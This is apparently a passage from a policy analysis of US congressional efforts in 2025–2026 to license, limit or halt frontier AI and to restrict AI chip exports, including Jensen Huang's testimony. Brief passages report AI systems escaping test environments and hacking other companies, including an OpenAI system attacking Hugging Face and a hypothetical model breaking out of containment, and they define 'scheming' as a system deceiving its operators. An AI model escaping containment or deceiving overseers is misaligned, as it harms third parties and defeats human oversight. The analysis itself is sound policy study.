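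Companies also hire people who know how Congress works. Meghan Dorn worked for Lindsey Graham for five years before becoming an in-house lobbyist at OpenAI in October 2024, MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI has upped its lobbying efforts nearly sevenfold* (2025). A former aide knows which colleagues handle a subject and what they need, and so can more easily provide the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff describe. Dorn's job alone does not show that she changed anyone's position, and Graham had already supported licensing AI in May 2023.

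Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report, based on anonymous sources, that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put their agreement on hold. If this is true, one company had enough influence to delay the Senate majority leader. The senators may have wanted Anthropic's endorsement to win over colleagues who cared about safety, or they may have needed its technical advice. The report is second-hand, and someone who wanted to blame Anthropic for a failing negotiation would have had a reason to leak it.

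Members also sought advice from people who did not sell AI. According to IAPP, Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, invited colleagues to a closed-door session with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. But the session was a legislative subsidy too, because such experts have their own aims and Tegmark's institute lobbies Congress.

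House Democrats were also preparing to create a select committee on AI if they won a majority in November. Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu were leading the effort, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. The committee would have subpoena power, which it could use if a company gave it an incomplete answer.

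## Bills to license, limit or halt frontier AI

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Several members of Congress preferred to require developers to get approval from inspectors or officials before a release. A few wanted to limit how fast AI improves or to ban the most powerful systems. The earliest of these bills came from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had published a licensing framework together in 2023.

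### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill reflects much of what the companies had forecast, describing AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". It also defines terms from safety research, such as "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it.

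The Energy Department would have 90 days to create a program for testing advanced AI systems. The department has long experience with classified research because it oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and model weights. Anyone who did not comply could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, $1 million was the maximum fine for each day of a violation.

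The bill sets no standard that a model has to meet, although it looks like licensing. Suppose the testers find that a model from Corvane, the invented company in earlier examples, can plan an attack on a power grid. They would give Corvane a formal report on the risk, but Corvane could still release the model if it had taken part in the program and supplied what officials asked for. Officials might argue that a developer has not participated until testing is finished, but that could only delay a release. The ban therefore mainly punishes withholding information. It applies only when a developer gives outsiders access, so Corvane could keep using the model internally.

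Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the test results to guide a later law. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on automated monitoring of computing hardware. The program would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalization would be the strongest form of government direction, because the government could decide what the developers built. But the Energy Department would only have to describe the option, and Congress would need to pass another law to use it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

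If Congress had enacted the bill on January 1, 2026, the testing program would have been due by April 1 and the plan by December 27. Members who drafted bills that autumn could have used months of government test results. Instead, they relied on what companies disclosed about their own models and on a voluntary federal framework that the administration kept secret.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a "nascent consensus" that developers of frontier models should have to test them and be open about the results. It cited Dario Amodei's call for disclosure before release, but said he had not endorsed this bill. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who was then pushing for federal rules to prevent what he called a chaotic patchwork of state laws.

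### The MONITOR Act

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, explained why he wanted a law nearly three months before he introduced a bill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind" for years from companies and researchers, many of them in his state. He doubted that all of his colleagues had been listening. He argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" and especially liked the idea of independent monitors inside them.

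Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a "full-on licensing regime", while Schiff's office called the bill's rules "commonsense" in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. IVOs would evaluate the models, as in the FRONTIER Act, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

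Hashim and colleagues also write that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. This fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6, which the company launched broadly only after the government agreed. But OpenAI could in principle have refused to wait, because Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement. Under MONITOR, a developer that released a model without approval would break the law.

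Schiff will have to file the bill again in January, when his party takes control of Congress.

### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California wrote the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". Speaker Mike Johnson's view is almost the opposite, that the companies could police themselves. Jacobs pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

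Maloy instead emphasized making companies show that they had "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, and leaving Utah free to set its own safeguards. Many Republicans had opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws for a similar reason. A bill that treats federal rules as a minimum may therefore suit some conservatives better than one that overrides the states, even if its federal rules are stricter.

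The draft combines disclosure with much stronger controls. Companies would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and the government could seek civil penalties for violations. Hashim and colleagues, who consider it the strongest of the three main bills, describe four further provisions:

- Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it.
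- Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.
- CAISI could make companies keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, and maintain a set level of human oversight.

The liability provision would have mattered in July, when an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when most of the evidence is inside the company. If the final text removes that requirement, a victim like Hugging Face could recover its losses by showing that the developer's system caused them. This would encourage developers to prevent small and medium-sized accidents, but it would do less to prevent the worst ones, since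 a company could not pay for a trillion dollars of damage.

The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Trump signed the bill on March 1, 2027, most of its rules would apply from September 1, 2028. OpenAI predicted in 2026 that it might fully automate AI research within 18 months, or by mid-2028 at the latest. If that happened, CAISI would gain the power to forbid fully automated research only after a company had achieved it.

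### One model under both bills

Suppose Congress had enacted either bill by early 2027 and all its rules were in force by October 2028, when Corvane starts training a model called Tern. It finishes in February 2029, gives Tern to its own researchers in March and wants to sell it in June.

| Stage | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Training (October to February) | Corvane does not yet need approval. | CAISI can hold Corvane to a limit on the growth of capabilities, or on inputs such as computing power. |
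| Internal use (March) | Corvane does not yet need approval. | Government evaluators test Tern first. It has to meet federal safety standards. |
| Release (June) | An IVO evaluates Tern. Corvane cannot release it without approval. | Evaluators test it before release. The Commerce Secretary can block it as unacceptably dangerous. |
| After release | The government can block a model that it finds dangerous. | The Secretary can issue an emergency order if Tern poses a serious and immediate danger. Victims can sue over its unintended actions. |

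Suppose that in March Tern escapes from Corvane's test environment and breaks into another company's servers. The evaluators required by SAFE might have noticed the weakness before Corvane's researchers started using the model. MONITOR's approval requirement would not apply until three months after the escape. The government might still be able to use its separate power to block dangerous models, but officials would first have to learn about the problem. The system in the OpenAI incident also escaped during testing, so a license required only for release would probably not have prevented the escape.

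The bills also differ in what happens if nobody decides. Under MONITOR, Corvane cannot sell Tern until it receives approval, even if no official has found anything wrong. Under SAFE, a model that meets the standards can go on sale unless the Secretary acts. Licensing is safer if officials tend to miss dangers, but it does more harm if they tend to be slow.

If the same escape had happened in 2027, during SAFE's 18-month delay, Corvane would have faced no government evaluators or binding standards. The Secretary could have issued an emergency order, but would have had to rely largely on what Corvane chose to report.

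### Banning superintelligence

In early September 2026, Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). On September 23, he unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

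A pause would stop work that companies are doing now, while a ban on superintelligence would let them continue until they came close to building it. The ban's effect would depend on how the law defined superintelligence. Chess programs have been better than any person for decades, and by late 2026 AI models were producing important original results in mathematics. If the law covered any system that outperforms people in one field, it would ban existing products. If it covered only systems that outperform people at everything, a developer could legally build one that was better than people at hacking and persuasion but worse at plumbing. The regulator would also need a test that detects dangerous systems before anyone finishes building them.

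In the House, Ro Khanna published a five-step plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Later in September he was preparing the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

Khanna's plan would keep the ban in place until the government adopted safeguards, so companies would have a strong reason to want the government to finish them. SAFE would let developers continue as before, apart from emergency orders, while the agencies prepared for 18 months. Khanna's approach is better suited to a danger that may arrive soon. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and he would have to decide how much of that counts as self-improvement. A broad definition would stop a large part of the industry's work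 on the day the bill became law.

A much milder House bill on self-improvement, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors without people. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a direct response to the July statement in which employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace development. Tracking alone would not slow development, but it would give officials better information, which they would need to enforce Khanna's ban or SAFE's limits.

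### Is a limit on pace restraint or direction?

Most of these provisions fit the categories of restraint, direction and disclosure fairly easily.

| Provision | Proposal | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing; handing over code and weights | Risk Evaluation Act | Disclosure, enforced by a ban on deployment |
| Options for nationalization | Risk Evaluation Act | A study of direction |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Restraint |
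| Safety frameworks, incident reports and evaluators inside companies | SAFE | Disclosure |
| Binding standards, blocked releases and emergency orders | SAFE | Restraint |
| Liability for models' unintended actions | SAFE | Closest to restraint, since it makes risky releases more expensive |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE | Restraint, but could become direction |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders's bill | Restraint |
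| Ban on self-improving AI until safeguards exist | Khanna's plan | Restraint |

The limit on growth is the hardest to classify. The draft text that Hashim and colleagues quote would let CAISI require companies to "specify" and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing frontier models. If every company had to obey the same limit, this would be restraint, because the government would be deciding how fast they could go but not what they built.

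CAISI would start to direct companies' research if it set different limits for different purposes. For example, it might let Corvane improve a model's ability to find new drugs by any amount but hold its hacking ability nearly constant. Corvane would then have good reason to move its researchers into medicine. The safety argument for this is strong, since hacking is more dangerous than drug discovery, but officials would also be influencing what the company makes. They would go further if they exempted models built for the military, because Corvane could then develop its best systems fastest by working for the Pentagon.

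The word "specify" seems to mean that the company would write its own limit and CAISI would enforce it. The company could choose a limit too loose to slow it down, so the power would be weak unless CAISI could reject the limit. If it could, the two sides would probably negotiate, and CAISI might ask for other changes in return for a looser limit.

A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because officials can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. But it would become less effective as algorithms improved. Suppose CAISI lets Corvane triple the computing power it uses for training each year. If better algorithms also double what Corvane gets from each operation every year, its effective computing power grows sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 years.

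| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Yearly growth in effective computing power | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 25 months |
| 2 times | 6 times | 15 months |
| 4 times | 12 times | 11 months |

Amodei estimated in 2023 that the effectiveness of algorithms doubled every year, which is the rate in the second row. The third row shows what might happen if AI made research much faster. In that case, the limit would delay Corvane by less than half as long as it would with no progress in algorithms, just when the sponsors would most want a delay. CAISI could tighten the limit, or use its power over human oversight to slow the research. Hashim and colleagues think that power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

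### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Opponents of regulation say that limits on American developers would help China, an argument that applies more strongly to some bills than others. An emergency order would hold back one model, while a limit on growth would slow every American frontier developer. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy did not mention China in their joint statement, but they could reply that CAISI would not have to set a limit and could loosen one if Chinese companies got too close to catching up. Sanders's permanent ban has no such flexibility. He unveiled it as technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, and the ban would make more sense with an international agreement.

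Another objection is that the government lacks the staff to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this about an OpenAI proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute pointed out that the effectiveness of such a rule depends on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI had four teams that each needed 60 days to evaluate a model, it could finish about 24 evaluations a year. If developers submitted 36 models, about 12 would be released without a finished evaluation. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, those 12 would still be waiting at the end of the year, and the last would wait another six months. Officials would be under heavy pressure to approve models they had barely examined.

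*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) answers that people who doubt the government "seem to have lost faith that we can do hard things". It proposes hazard levels for AI, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. It would also place examiners inside AI companies, much as Defense Department staff work in weapons plants. These precedents show that the government can inspect dangerous industries from the inside, but nuclear inspectors can rely on well-understood physics, and nobody has an equally reliable way to predict what a new AI model will do. The framework would give agencies six months to publish the hazard levels. The delay in SAFE is 18 months, while Hawley and Blumenthal would give the Energy Department three months to set up its program.

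MONITOR would leave the evaluations to private verifiers, which could ease the government's staffing problem if enough competent ones existed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no private market for this work exists yet, so the government has to do it at first and can later hand it over to companies it approves. This is a good reason to prefer SAFE's evaluators in the first few years. Those evaluators would still need legal terms they could apply consistently, and "unacceptably dangerous" could be as hard to define as the terms in an earlier law on reporting cyber incidents. The institute notes that four years after Congress passed that law, officials had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

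Critics of licensing also say it protects large companies. If approval cost $20 million, Corvane would spend 0.3% of its three-year revenue of $6 billion on it, while Harrow, the small developer from the earlier example, would spend two-thirds of its $30 million. SAFE might cost Harrow less, because government employees would do the testing, unless Commerce charged for it. But a limit on how fast capability may grow could preserve the leader's advantage. If Corvane scores 100, Harrow scores 50 and neither may more than double its score in a year, Harrow cannot catch up as long as Corvane doubles its score every year. CAISI could avoid this by applying the limit only to the most capable models. Maloy described the bill as one for the companies "building the most powerful AI systems", which suggests she would accept such an exception.

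The risk of abuse by the executive branch may be the most serious objection, given what happened to Anthropic in June. All three of the December bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models. Under MONITOR, a president who wanted to punish a company might not need to issue an order, since officials could delay the company's application. SAFE's emergency power, which Jacobs called "targeted", requires someone to act openly. The sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process". Deadlines for decisions and quick access to a court would make that promise more credible, but they would also give companies more opportunities to delay a justified order.

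### How much support do these bills have?

Eight members led the proposals from Hawley and Blumenthal, Schiff, the SAFE sponsors, Sanders and Khanna. They are two Republicans, five Democrats and an independent, or about 1.5% of the 535 voting members of Congress. The other members are not necessarily opposed, since most never sponsor a bill on a subject outside their committees, and many wait to see what their leaders will support.

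Sponsorship is also an uncertain guide to what the sponsors themselves want. Members can use a bill to attract attention or improve their bargaining position, and Gold described the progressives' plans as "laying down their markers" beside a milder Senate proposal. A sponsor might accept much less in a final deal, or support a strict bill partly because it has no chance of passing. An anonymous survey that made members and their aides choose between licensing, limits on growth and disclosure would measure their preferences better than a list of sponsors.

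Counting AI bills in general is even less informative, because a bill can concern AI without showing whether its sponsors want to slow down frontier AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) for June includes a bill from Democrats Madeleine Dean and Peter Welch to help copyright owners find out which of their works developers used for training. Another, from Republican Daniel Meuser and Democrat Ruben Gallego, would make online platforms take reasonable steps against fraudulent advertisements.

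The best sign of wider support for restraint was a bill that Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. It would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block certain unsafe models, though companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from a Reuters report that cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

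Cruz, who had held a hearing on removing barriers to AI sixteen months earlier, was now discussing a power to keep a model off the market. His public comments were narrower, mentioning only biological and nuclear threats, and he had canceled a markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. The leaders' draft would also have overridden state AI laws, while none of the three main bills in December would have displaced stronger state laws. By the autumn, blocking a dangerous model had support well beyond the sponsors of the strictest bills, but members had not agreed on who should judge the danger or how much power the states should keep.

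CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* examined several state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that resembled the industry's own practices had become law. In California and New York, however, most legislators had voted for restraint, in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and the governor had prevented it, so the pattern does not show that legislators prefer modest bills.

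## The annual defense bill: chip exports and planning for advanced AI

Sponsors of the bills to license or slow frontier AI still need a willing committee chair, floor time and a president who will sign. Members who lack these can instead try to add a measure to the annual defense bill, the NDAA. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had happened in this bill. It is the best place to see what members do about AI when a law is likely to result.

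### How a measure gets into the bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the Pentagon, but members of Congress also attach many largely unrelated provisions. The latest version, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains a forest act and a water resources act. Few members will vote against the defense bill over one AI provision they dislike. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted 37 AI-related sections in the NDAA that Trump signed in December 2025.

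Each chamber's Armed Services Committee writes its own version of the bill, and members propose amendments. Negotiators led by the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees then settle on a single text, which both chambers vote on. The leaders of other committees have to agree to any provision in their field, so the chair of Senate Banking has a say over export controls.

A measure that appears in only the House or Senate version of the defense bill can survive the negotiations between the two chambers, but anyone whose consent the negotiators need can keep it out without a public vote. The final bill is therefore better evidence of what congressional leaders will tolerate than of what most members want.

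### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, used the defense bill to propose the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It was the clearest proposal Congress has considered for directing this industry, because Congress would have been deciding who gets a scarce product.

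Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100,000 chips in a quarter, and a Chinese buyer with an export license offers a premium for 30,000 of them. GAIN's effect depends on how many chips Americans want. The last column shows a plain export ban for comparison.

| American orders | No rule | GAIN | Export ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 70,000 to Americans, 30,000 to China | 90,000 to Americans, 10,000 to China | 90,000 to Americans, none to China |
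| 60,000 | 60,000 to Americans, 30,000 to China | 60,000 to Americans, 30,000 to China | 60,000 to Americans, none to China |

GAIN changes nothing in the second row, because there are enough chips for everyone. One reason Nvidia gave for opposing the bill was that the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. If that was true, Nvidia would have lost few sales under the rule, though it might still have had to prove to officials that no American order was waiting.

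Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) lists Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) among the bill's supporters, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among its opponents. According to press reports, Amazon and Anthropic also supported it. Microsoft and Amazon buy huge numbers of chips for their cloud businesses, so the bill would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. ARI's argument was about national advantage. MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, called advanced chips the "jet engine" of the American AI industry.

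The House passed its defense bill on September 10 by 231–196, without GAIN or a separate bill on tracking chips, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). In the Senate, Armed Services chairman Roger Wicker put GAIN into his manager's amendment, a package of changes that senators take up together. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, urged Republicans to remove it. The administration wanted to flood world markets with American technology and feared GAIN would conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

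Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate passed its version of the defense bill in October with GAIN included. The vote is weak evidence that most senators wanted GAIN, because it was part of a larger package.

On December 3, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept GAIN out of the final text. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Washington that day, and Tom's Hardware, a technology site, linked the decision to his meetings with Trump and lawmakers. The White House had already been working against the bill for more than two months, so his visit probably helped complete that effort more than it changed anyone's mind. Huang said the bill would have hurt the United States and called the decision "wise", according to Wallstreetcn's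 *Jensen Huang successfully lobbied* (2025).

The White House had less success with preemption of state AI laws. It wanted preemption in the same bill, but opponents kept it out, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported.

Trump signed the law on December 18. It was the 65th year in a row that Congress had approved a defense bill (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The law restricted American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, but Congress was not willing to choose chipmakers' customers for them.

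### The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI

In section 1535 of the same law, Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for systems that did not exist yet. The Defense Secretary had until April 1, 2026, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, with the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its leaders. Its main duties are to:

- forecast the development of AI that could lead to AGI
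- assess how far rival countries have got and how they might use such systems
- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing AI more advanced than any existing system, including how people would keep control of it.

The committee has to report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and closes at the end of that year, which gives the Pentagon 11 months to act on the plan while the committee still exists. It is unclear whether the committee has produced anything so far. The deadline falls within the period in which Jack Clark told the House that "powerful AI" might become possible. If he was right, members will receive the plan at about the time the technology arrives.

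Section 1535 is still unusual, because Congress put the companies' forecast into law without waiting for proof that it was correct. Members had little reason to object, since the committee cannot require anything of a developer, and a member who thought AGI was 50 years away could vote for the section as routine planning.

Congress has more influence over developers when they sell to the Pentagon. Another section of the law requires the department to write security standards for the AI it buys and put them into contracts. A developer that found the standards too strict could refuse the work and sell to other customers, so this is a much weaker power than requiring a license. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) noted that the law, unlike Trump's AI Action Plan, combined a push for rapid adoption with some caution.

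### The chip measures in the 2026 bill

Banks and his allies returned in 2026 with a simpler idea. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to put three export measures into the defense bill. Mills (2026) describes one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, as part of the bill as of that month in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. This was apparently the House version, because the three measures were still only under consideration for the Senate version in November.

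The House passed its version on July 22 by 216–212. Most Democrats voted no because of Trump's war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the other version for the same reason, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The close vote is therefore not evidence of how members viewed the chip provisions. Mills reports that in September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften those provisions.

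All three measures were in the compromise text that negotiators published on December 8. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released it under the names of both its Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, which is a good sign for the bill's chances of passing.

| Measure | What it would do | Category |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | Restraint |
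| Chip Security Act | Requires businesses to track where advanced chips are | Mostly disclosure |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to stop selling China more kinds of chipmaking equipment | Restraint, mainly on foreign companies |

Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy. McGuire also said the Commerce Department would have to require a license for remote access to AI chips. This would address a large gap in the current controls. A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia over the internet, which a rule about where chips are located would not stop.

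The ban on Blackwell sales would still let China apply to buy the H200, a chip one generation older that Washington allows case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The White House says that keeping the most advanced chips from Chinese companies is already its policy. If so, the measure would mainly prevent Trump from changing that policy, for instance by offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in trade talks. If it took effect on January 1, 2027, it would last until at least July 2028, covering most of the period in which OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to take over much of AI research.

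The sponsors of the Chip Security Act said that the technology to track chips already existed, but Nvidia's trade association doubted that the requirements could work. One method uses the speed of light. If a buyer registers a chip in Singapore, a trusted server there sends it a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 400 kilometers away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 45 milliseconds, and a smuggler cannot make it arrive sooner. The method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to a device that stays in Singapore.

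The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account is more believable because Huang told senators in December that Nvidia had already deployed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. However, customers can decline Fleet Intelligence, which makes it easier to provide than a tool every buyer has to accept.

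Congress had replaced a plan to allocate chips with limits on selling them, so Nvidia could sell the chips it keeps from China to anyone else, in any order. The limits restrain chip and equipment makers, while American frontier developers would gain from weaker Chinese competitors. Clark had asked the House for tighter chip controls in 2025, so at least one frontier developer wanted much the same thing as a good part of Congress.

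By December 9, neither chamber had voted on the compromise, though the House could do so within days.

### Nvidia's chief executive before Congress

On December 3, 2026, exactly a year after the news that GAIN was out of the defense bill, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about whether Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China. Members of two House committees had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on December 1.

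They were most interested in Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia's chips. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert sensitive AI technology to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the company has denied wrongdoing.

Huang's position changed over the three days. In his statement to the House, he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". By the end of that interview, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, he had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, treats this as a reversal, though both statements could be true, since the chips might have reached China through someone else. But Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*,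 his written testimony to the Senate, was more careful: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He added that recent media reports raised further questions and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

Huang's main defense was that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The Commerce Department's export regulations set a stricter test than belief. Under them, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts. So it was a serious charge when Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness", the phrase Curi (2026) takes as its title.

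Some evidence supports Nvidia. The company says Commerce never sent it an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed, which would have formally warned it that it needed a license to ship to that customer. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed voluntarily in June 2025, though it knew by then that officials were interested, because Commerce investigators had asked for its sales records a month earlier. Meeks also wanted to know why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns. Huang told senators that Nvidia sells to computer makers and often cannot see who ends up using a chip. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes a Justice Department official who said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

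The accuracy of Huang's answers was also disputed. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that the House committees counted 138 replies of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in a transcript of more than 250 pages, or about one per page. The members who did the counting were his critics, and a chief executive may well not remember a customer's order history. The questions he could not answer matter more than the number of them. According to the Republican majority's summary, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Earlier in the year, he had told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of them.

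Elizabeth Warren pressed Huang on that claim in the Senate and said afterward that he had "demonstrably lied to Congress", Hashim and colleagues report. Huang answered, "I made statements that were truthful", according to *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026). A false statement to Congress is a crime only if the speaker knows it is false. Nvidia might have counted the chips without Huang remembering the total, so the contradiction does not prove Warren's allegation. It did give senators good reason to ask for the company's records.

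Republicans were just as hostile. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board. Katie Britt of Alabama rejected Huang's argument for letting China buy older chips. Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the committee, said the senators were "of one mind" on national security, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Scott asked whether companies could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

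Lawmakers had been working on the export bills for months, and Scott gave the last approval they needed before he opened the hearing. This order of events only partly supports The Business Times, which credits the hearing with speeding up the bills. The months of reports about smuggling probably influenced Scott more than anything Huang said that day. The reports also made it politically risky for a senator to do Nvidia a favor. In 2025 the company could rely on the White House to help keep a measure out of the defense bill. A year later Trump still supported Huang in public, but the three measures made it into the final text.

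Members were still pursuing the subject. Huang was due to appear before the House Intelligence Committee on December 10, and the Banking Committee had authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

### Research money and public computing

Congress has long funded computing and AI, and those efforts have often begun in the annual defense bill. The bill itself provides no money, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) points out. Congress authorized grants for American chip factories in the defense bill it enacted in January 2021, but did not provide the $39 billion for them until the CHIPS and Science Act 19 months later.

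Congress funded research well below the level it had authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act. The act authorized $15.65 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but appropriators provided about $9.06 billion, or 58 percent.

Shared public computing has advanced even more slowly. In the defense bill of January 2021, Congress created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give university researchers the chips and data that only large companies can afford. The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with help from companies that included Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sponsors have introduced the CREATE AI Act more than once to make the program permanent, but Congress has apparently not passed it.

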